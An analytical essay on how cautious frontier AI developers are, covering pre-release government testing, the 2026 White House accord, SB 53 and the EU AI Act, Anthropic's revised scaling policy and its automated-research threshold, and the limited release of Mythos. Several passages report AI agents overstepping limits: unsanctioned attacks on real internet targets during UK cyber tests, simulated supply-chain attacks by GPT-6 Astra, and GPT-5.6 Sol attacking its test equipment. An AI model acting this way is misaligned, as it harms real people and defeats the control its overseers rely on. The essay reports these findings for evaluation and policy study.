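In the American half of the hacking tests, o1 solved 45% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges, while the best of the older models used for comparison solved 35%. It solved three cryptography problems that none of those models could. On a set of AI development tasks, it did about as well as the best of them. These results suggested that o1 had improved moderately in one dangerous skill, hacking, but not much in another, AI development.

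OpenAI released o1 to ChatGPT's paying users on 5 December, 13 days before the institutes published their findings. Neither OpenAI nor the institutes reported that the test changed the release. The episode shows that OpenAI kept its promise of access. But the findings gave little reason to change the release, so the episode is almost no evidence of whether OpenAI would have held o1 back if the test had gone badly.

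GPT-5.5 is more informative because that test did go badly. The British institute found a jailbreak, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in response but did not wait for the institute to verify the fix. Transformer argued that this might have been acceptable in 2023 but no longer was, given what the models could do. A high-assurance developer would have waited, but a rushed reasonable developer might well fix the known flaw and launch on schedule, as OpenAI did.

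### More companies join in 2026

Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI, the US institute's successor, test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements at the same time. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. Meta is not among the five developers the article names, although the article describes the agreements as covering every major American developer.

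OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements 21 months before the others, which is some evidence that they were more willing to let the American government test their models. The difference is smaller than it looks for Google, which had been giving models to the British institute. The later agreements came one day after reports that the Trump administration was considering compulsory reviews before release. A company that expects a compulsory review gives up little by agreeing to a voluntary one, so the later agreements are weaker evidence of caution than the ones from 2024.

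The value of the promise also depends on the tester. CAISI has no permanent legal basis, and its director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days in 2026. Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the government, and White House officials were reportedly concerned about those ties. If an institute loses staff or political support, companies can provide all the access they promised and still release models that nobody in government has examined closely.

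Testing has become riskier. In July 2026 the UK institute set AI agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the rest. The companies did not sell either model in the configuration tested. A developer can now reasonably ask whether a government's test setup is secure before handing over its most capable model, which would have seemed a weak excuse in 2023.

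In an evaluation published on 28 September 2026, the UK institute also found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations. Such attacks reach a target by tampering with software or services it relies on. OpenAI had released Astra on 3 September as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under the company's own framework.

OpenAI had looked for similar behavior before the launch and found much less of it. In one test, staff gave Astra extremely difficult hacking problems and planted a shortcut that required attacking the equipment running the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra never made such an attack, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial one in 55% of attempts. Four private red-teaming companies also looked for ways around Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a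 serious one.

These results don't contradict the British ones, because a model can stay within a boundary in one setting and cross it in another. OpenAI had warned that finding no attacks in its test did not show that Astra would stay within every boundary in real use. But the difference is a good reason to let in testers who design their own experiments. It would be a better argument for testing before release if the public had seen the British result before 3 September, rather than 25 days after customers got the model.

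### The order and the accord

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 under which developers can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported that he had refused to sign an earlier version on 21 May, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The main change was to shorten the review from the earlier version's 90 days, according to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*.

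The order envisages at most thirty days, or about 21 working days. That is far longer than the British institute had with Claude Opus 4.6, but close to the 20 working days that the EU's code of practice treats as a minimum for most of its evaluations. The order also leaves the decision to the company. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) quotes a clause stating that nothing in the relevant section authorizes compulsory licensing or "preclearance" of new models.

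Outsiders may struggle to learn which developers give the government the full 30 days and which give it only a few hours. A group led by the National Security Agency, the American electronic intelligence service, was to draw up the detailed arrangements, and *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticised the resulting framework as secretive. Some secrecy is reasonable when the subject is hacking.

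On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It describes four layers of controls, which National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* sets out in detail:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons.
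- A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
- An independent committee of the board reads both sets of reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The list does not include government testing. The company can choose and pay its own auditor, and it doesn't have to publish what the auditor finds. The signatories also did not agree on what the board must do if the auditor reports a serious danger, which is when a promise would matter most.

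Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Even the moral obligation is vague, because the signatories wrote that they "believe each company should implement" the four layers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that nobody can prove such a statement false. The companies used the firmer word "will" only when they promised to meet regularly to set standards. The Newswire writer, who used to negotiate national security agreements with companies, also considers the accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments. Those commitments were already vague enough to cause many of the disagreements between Wang and colleagues' two scorers.

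*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break public commitments. This would work best against a company that had made a clear factual claim, such as that an outsider had audited its controls, and would be hard to use against one that had only stated a belief about what companies should do.

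It is too early to say whether the signatories have kept the accord, but some have to change more than others to comply. OpenAI and Anthropic already worked with outside evaluators, so they could sign without changing much. xAI mentioned no outside safety testers in its report on Grok 4.5 that July. If its later reports describe an independent audit, the accord probably changed xAI's practice. If they don't, xAI may still have commissioned one and kept it private, as the accord allows.

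Companies have signed two more pledges since. In November ten of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", agreeing to allow some independent testing of their models and to shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta had not signed. In December Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten general principles for "responsible development", according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

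Google already lets two governments test its models, and a company may decline to sign a declaration for reasons that have little to do with its contents. Google's decision not to sign is therefore weak evidence that it prefers promises that don't involve testing. The number of pledges a company has signed is not very informative either, because by the end of 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had signed nearly everything on offer, and signing one more took them very little effort. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for mandatory testing, which goes well beyond the accord.

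### What the law now requires

Some of these promises have become legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

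The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the gravest risks. Companies can show that they are doing so by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign the safety part of the code agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models by the time they put it on the market, and usually to bring in independent evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety part, and Meta refused to sign.

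A transparency report from 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of a developer's own caution than one from 2024, since the company may have published it only to comply with SB 53. Laws still help predict what companies will do. If SB 53 stays in force, developers will probably keep publishing frameworks and reports whatever they think of them, and that makes the world somewhat safer. But this does not show that they would take similar care over matters the law leaves to them. California requires a company to describe its tests, but not to give outside testers a minimum number of days or to delay a release if they want more time.

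None of the three laws requires a government test before release. Developers still give CAISI and the British institute access voluntarily, so this access remains one of the better ways to compare companies. The most informative cases will be those in which the testers find a serious problem shortly before a launch. A developer that then delays the release so the testers can check the fix will have done something that neither the law nor any of its signed promises clearly required.

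## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its pause commitment

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing models whenever its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. Because a pause would have been costly, keeping this promise would have been much better evidence of caution than signing a pledge or publishing a system card. The promise never led to a pause, and Anthropic withdrew it in February 2026. Less than nine months later, the company announced that it had met a threshold that might have required it to stop under the old promise.

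### How the 2023 policy worked

The first Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The chatbots of 2023 were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it could substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed some ability to act on its own. Each higher level required stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined.

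Anthropic had to repeat its tests whenever a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold, or after three months of further improvements. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Anthropic also had to leave a sixfold safety margin, so that the tests would flag a model well before it became dangerous. If a model was about to reach a level whose safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to wait. It committed to pause "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures", a passage that Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes from a 2023 discussion.

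The policy had an escape clause from the beginning. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop the catastrophe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research institute GovAI, traces the clause's history. In version 2, from October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In return, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall risk and make a significant effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

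The 2024 clause was much easier to meet than the 2023 one. It required only a careless competitor, and there was a good chance that one would emerge. The 2023 clause had required that someone else be about to cause a catastrophe, which Anthropic would be racing to prevent.

### ASL-3 in use

Anthropic first applied the stricter standard on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. These included classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic was not sure that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for biological weapons. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explains that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic could have used this uncertainty as an excuse not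 to apply the safeguards, so its decision to apply them is good evidence that the policy influenced its behavior.

However, Anthropic had removed two of its requirements that spring. One, from the 2023 policy, obliged it to define the tests for ASL-4 by the time it had an ASL-3 model. Anthropic dropped this requirement on 31 March 2025, 52 days before releasing Opus 4, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in distinct levels.

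On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic published version 2.2, which no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, or employees working under a foreign state's control, from stealing the model. Previously, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated state-controlled insiders. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the company reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees were capable of stealing the model.

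That argument is reasonable, but it leaves out that Anthropic can't recall a stolen model once someone has posted it online, whereas it can fix a jailbreak. The timing is also awkward, because a company learns more when a standard makes it improve its security than when it adjusts the standard a week before the deadline. Still, Anthropic listed both changes publicly and kept the classifiers, its main defense against the threat it had described.

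### What version 3.0 kept and what it dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to take alone.

| If models can… | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that neither use nor theft of the model makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
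| Help expert teams make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend ASL-3 safeguards to more uses and propose policies to governments | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers |
| Sabotage the organisations that rely on them | Report on the models' abilities, monitoring and risk | Make a strong argument that the models will not do so |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research | Research better security, log all critical AI development, test alignment and improve red teaming | Make a strong argument that covers state-backed thieves, malicious insiders and misaligned models |

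The "strong argument" in the last column is close to a safety case. Anthropic in effect described what a high-assurance developer would do and explained that it could not promise to do the same.

The firmest commitment in version 3.0 is to keep the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic already had. Anthropic gave up more of its commitments at the higher levels. Once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the old policy required Anthropic to make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 drops that requirement and reduces protection against theft by hostile states, which the RAND research institute calls Security Level 4, to a recommendation.

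Two new documents partly make up for this. The Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments", but it promises to grade its own progress and not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic met one goal in October 2026, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which it compared with its bug bounty programs. That counts in the Roadmap's favor, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

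Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months, give the company's overall judgment of the danger and its reasons for going ahead. They also cover internal models that pose significant extra risk. This is an improvement on a system card, since frontier developers now have models far more powerful than those they sell. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals would pose the danger anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Outside review is required only when a report covers models past the research threshold and omits so much that readers can't judge the risk.

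The word "delay" survives mainly in Appendix A, on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay development and release as needed in two situations:

- It has a model past the research threshold, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

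Anthropic also promises to try to match any rival's better safeguard if it can do so at similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay while it does so.

These conditions leave out the most likely case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. One careless competitor cancels the duty to match the others. The promise to wait when far ahead resembles Greenblatt's Plan C, in which a leading company uses its lead to work on safety. However, the audience Kokotajlo polled expected a lead of only three months. Anthropic could easily decide that three months was not "significant", or that it had no clear evidence of a lead at all.

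Five weeks later, in version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it might also pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This wording leaves the decision to Anthropic's leaders. Mowshowitz called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

### Competitor clauses at other developers

OpenAI had adopted a similar exception almost a year earlier, in the Preparedness Framework it published in April 2025. It reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable protection. But it must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

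Google's framework from February 2025 is vaguer. Google describes some of its safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, because they would do society little good unless everyone adopted them, and says its own adoption may depend on what others do. Anthropic took a similar position a year later. Meta assigns a model its highest risk level only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that merely matched a rival's might never qualify.

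The reasoning behind all these clauses is better for some risks than for others. Suppose four companies have models that could give a terrorist the same help with a biological weapon. The first company to release its model without safeguards adds nearly all the danger, and the other three add little by following. OpenAI's clause fits this reasoning because it applies only after a rival has acted. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy also covered a rival that was about to cross the threshold, and going first in that case could give terrorists several extra months of access.

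Misaligned models are different, because each may be a separate source of danger. If each of four models had an independent 5% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes would be about 19%. A company cannot excuse its own 5% by pointing out that three others are also taking the chance. (The chances would not be fully independent in reality, since one catastrophe might make the others irrelevant, but the point survives.)

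OpenAI's written rule is now stricter than Anthropic's in one respect. OpenAI must keep its safeguards unless a rival's conduct justifies lowering them, while Anthropic does not have to adopt the strongest safeguards unless its rivals do or it is well ahead. This difference is weak evidence of which company is more careful, because Anthropic's plans are more detailed and OpenAI still decides whether a model has reached a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient.

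### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic mainly argues that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

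Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original promises, led the work on version 3.0. In 2023 he had written a story of catastrophe in which companies fixed visible problems and raced on. Karnofsky argued that a company knows too little to choose binding rules years in advance, and that strong regulation did not look likely. He also feared that "overreaching" could do harm without political support for slowing down. According to GovAI's summary of the case for the change, the old rules also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

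The incentive problem is real, and Anthropic's experience with biology shows how much room ambiguous tests leave for denial. The argument from impossibility is weaker. Anthropic cited RAND's Security Level 5, which RAND considers currently impossible, as an example of how hard the higher levels were. But version 3.0 recommends security roughly at Level 4, even for models that automate AI research. The impossibility of Level 5 does not explain why Anthropic won't commit to Level 4 on its own either.

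The argument from competition also has a difficulty. When Anthropic explained why a pause by one responsible developer might backfire, it wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen". So it gave up the promise in advance, because it expected the situation to arise, rather than invoking its escape clause in response to a particular rival.

Williams and Freund were rather negative about the new policy at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three choices: keep the commitment and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer more transparency. They preferred the last, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They still worried that Anthropic had made it easier to release a model with unacceptable risks, since a report admitting to such risks would cause much less alarm than a broken pause commitment. They also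 worried that other companies might weaken their own policies without publishing anything in return.

They also suggested commitments that Anthropic could easily have made by itself, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases its most capable models. A company might refuse to stop for a year because its rivals would continue, but competition is a poor reason to refuse a board vote.

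### The threshold arrives

The research threshold was the first serious test of the new policy. In version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. Under version 3.1, the threshold would instead be met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if Anthropic were to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research.

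In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective computing power grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling that rate means two years' worth of such growth in one year, a factor of 9² = 81.

Measuring this has been difficult. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the relevant section of Anthropic's first Risk Report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small, coarsely worded staff survey and had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of the research itself.

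In its second Risk Report, in August, Anthropic wrote that the indicators suggested a speed-up of less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR had access to a private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. The public statement was true, but a reader would not have guessed from it how close Anthropic was to the threshold. In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean growth of about 76 times, and the threshold is 81 times. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

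METR published a broader assessment on the same day, 5 November, after spending 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. It also gives a wider range for the overall speed-up, of 1.3 to 3 times.

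That range is very wide for a rule whose threshold is 2. Applied to Anthropic's example, it implies that a year of progress could mean growth of anywhere from 17 to 729 times. Well-informed people disagreed accordingly. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the threshold already looked crossed. Greenblatt, by contrast, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

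Anthropic deserves credit for inviting METR in, since it could have predicted that the findings would be uncomfortable. But it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give rivals "a roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). This defense is plausible, because what speeds up Anthropic's research would probably speed up its competitors' too. The redactions also mean that outsiders must trust METR, and that METR must trust Anthropic not to have withheld anything else that mattered.

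Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and three versions of its prospectus show how its position changed. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on its current models. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. A company selling shares can face lawsuits if it hides important risks, so the disclosure is weaker evidence of candor than a voluntary one would have been.

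The announcement did not oblige Anthropic to stop. At that point, its policy calls for the security research, record-keeping, alignment tests and red teaming in the company's own plan, and outside review of its reports. The company wrote that it was evaluating the implications, and a week earlier it had said it was considering a policy update to preserve human control over the development of its models (UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*).

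Under version 2.2, the consequences could have been much greater. GovAI notes that version 3.0 defined the threshold the way Anthropic had previously measured its highest level of research automation. At that level, Anthropic would have needed protection against theft by hostile states. Without it, Anthropic would have had to pause or use its escape clause. Anthropic removed the pause commitment about eight and a half months before it would have faced that choice. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky has argued that weak security against theft is not a good enough reason to slow down even at that level of automation.

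### A broken promise or an old condition

Anthropic's critics say it dropped the commitment when keeping it began to hurt the company. Its defenders say it was honestly stating a condition that had always applied, since no company in a race could have made a promise to stop that held regardless of what others did.

The policy's text partly supports the defenders, because every version had an escape clause and Anthropic always reserved the right to revise the policy. But the condition changed. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will adopt stronger ones if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. This matters most when nobody knows how careful the rivals are, which is most of the time, because that uncertainty used to be a reason to stop and is now a reason to continue.

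Anthropic's staff had also presented the promise as firm. When a critic complained in 2023 that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic could not have read it. He listed among the policy's strengths a requirement to define the next set of conditions by the time Anthropic reached ASL-3, a requirement the company later dropped. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger maintains that he was describing what the conditions were, not promising that they would never change.

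Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, largely conceded the wider complaint. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 many staff, himself included, had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgment. He recalled that staff were discussing something like the new policy as early as January 2025. If so, Anthropic let outsiders rely on the old promise for more than a year while its staff openly considered replacing it. These discussions did not amount to a decision, though, and Mowshowitz confirmed that the board approved the change only shortly before its publication.

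Mowshowitz and Habryka both think Anthropic was right to abandon a policy it was not going to follow, but should still answer for breaking its word. Mowshowitz adds that some people chose to work for Anthropic, or support it, partly because of such assurances. This is the most persuasive version of the charge, because even a good reason for breaking a promise doesn't help the people who relied on it.

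The charge became part of a wider campaign that autumn. The Next Web reported that on 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers cited the abandoned pause commitment. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories included Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagreed about what Anthropic should have done instead. Hendrycks, the center's director, has advised xAI, though that does not affect whether the criticism is correct.

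Dario Amodei had already answered a similar list of complaints, including one about version 3.0, from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei replied by citing actions that had disadvantaged the company, including strict filtering of biology questions, the delay of Mythos and a clash with the Department of War. These actions are better evidence of Anthropic's caution than any policy wording. They also suggest that its caution depends less on written rules than on what its leaders think is right at the time.

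On both readings, a written threshold will probably not make Anthropic stop while its rivals continue, which is the main point for a caution baseline. The readings differ on whether Anthropic will keep its remaining promises. If it gives up commitments when they become burdensome, it will probably weaken the Roadmap's harder security goals as their deadlines approach. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, already expects it to adjust any threshold that it crosses without obvious harm. If it was only correcting a promise that no single company could keep, the security goals will probably survive, because Anthropic chose them as things it could do alone.

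Both readings allow for voluntary caution, which forecasts based on Anthropic's documents may underestimate. In October, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would leave most slowing down to the industry as a whole. A month later, Anthropic unilaterally delayed a training run. Mowshowitz had promised in April to publicly admit he was wrong about the policy if Anthropic ever made a significant sacrifice by pausing for an extended period.

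## Models Anthropic held back from release in 2022, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has held models back from the public three times when it could have made money by releasing them. It kept its first chatbot private in 2022, delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by about ten days in 2025, and limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in 2026. The models already existed in each case, so we can't infer from these decisions whether Anthropic would stop training a new one.

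### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public, according to the company's *Core Views on AI Safety*. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

Dario Amodei explained the decision on a podcast in early 2026. Anthropic had worried that a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely, NDTV reports. Once another company had started the race, Anthropic felt free to join it. He thought the world had probably gained "a few months" and Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

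According to *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, the decision likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but that is clear only in hindsight. Amodei knew that a release might bring his startup of about 50 people fame and fortune, but nobody had yet shown how many people wanted a chatbot. He knowingly gave up a promising but uncertain opportunity, which is a smaller sacrifice than knowingly giving up billions.

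Amodei's account is flattering and comes years after the event, but it has some support. In *Core Views*, which Anthropic wrote soon after it began to offer Claude, the company said it did not want to speed up AI progress and tried to be thoughtful about demonstrating new capabilities.

The decision is weaker evidence of how Anthropic behaves once a race has begun. The company's restraint ended after a rival moved, and its 2026 policy also makes delay depend on what competitors do. By March 2024 it was selling Claude 3, which Perrigo describes as, by some measures, the most capable public model at the time.

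### Ten days for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In mid-February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team told Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. The model was days from release, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion.

The staff who tested models for such dangers were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California. They gathered in a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts and ran tests, with Amodei joining by video. They offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours so that the launch could stay on schedule. Amodei told Bloomberg Businessweek that he replied, "If you do that, you will not do a good job," and asked them to take longer.

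After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it under its ordinary safeguards. The whole delay lasted 10 days, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya's summary of a later TIME account.

The delay probably cost Anthropic little in sales, though Amodei called it "painful". Anthropic's annual revenue rate doubled from $1 billion to $2 billion in the four months to April, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. Ten days of revenue at those rates is between $27 million and $55 million, and much of that came from older models and would have come in anyway. The bigger risk was that a bad result would upset the investors.

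OpenAI handled the launch of GPT-4o differently. Both companies spent about a week on the final tests, but Anthropic moved its launch to make room for them, while OpenAI kept to its date. This is some evidence that Anthropic was more careful, though most of the account comes from Amodei himself.

It is less reassuring that the concern arose so late. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* reports that Anthropic had tested the model throughout its development, including versions that would answer unsafe requests, and that the model helped people do about 2.1 times as well on Anthropic's bioweapons evaluations. The alarm also turned out to be false, so the delay doesn't show what Anthropic would have done after a bad result. The release of Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards three months later is better evidence of that.

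### What Mythos Preview could do

The third case became public through a leak in late March 2026, when Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was testing a powerful unannounced model with a few customers. A spokesperson called it the most capable model the company had built and said Anthropic was "being deliberate about how we release it". On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available.

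Anthropic held the model back mainly because of its hacking ability. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in video software, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it.

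Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives more systematic results. On a set of 35 public hacking challenges, Mythos Preview succeeded in all ten attempts at each challenge, and Anthropic concluded that the test had become too easy to be informative. In late 2024, OpenAI's o1 had solved 45% of a set of 40 public challenges. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview scored 0.83, compared with 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model.

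The gap was wider when models had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so very reliably. Outside testers also found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours and that no frontier model had completed before.

These results overstate the danger to a well-defended target. The Firefox test left out some of the browser's usual protections, and the testers concluded only that the model could attack small company networks with weak security. But many real networks have weak security, and the newly found flaws were in software that nearly everyone uses.

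Neither Anthropic's safety framework nor any law required the restriction. The company states in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", and none of the policy's thresholds covers customers who use a model for hacking. It helped that Anthropic's leaders noticed a danger their written rules had missed, but outsiders can't predict when they will show the same restraint again.

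### Who got access, and for how long

Project Glasswing let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Its launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

The terms limited the partners to cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitored how they used the model but did not block suspicious requests, because the same request can come from an attacker or a defender. It offered up to $100 million worth of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free period, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

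Access then widened quickly. The table shows who could use Mythos Preview or its successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share one underlying model.

| Date in 2026 | Who had access |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff, to an early version |
| 7 April | About 50 organisations |
| Early June | About 200 organisations in more than 15 countries |
| 9 June | The public, through Fable 5, with added safeguards |
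| 12 June | No customers, after a US government order |
| 26 June | More than 100 US companies and agencies, through Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | The public again, through Fable 5 |

The public therefore waited nine weeks after the April announcement. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly Anthropic had gone from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version. However, Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had better safeguards, so the release did not break a promise. Anthropic never sold Mythos Preview to the general public, and it still limited Mythos 5, which lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards, to approved users.

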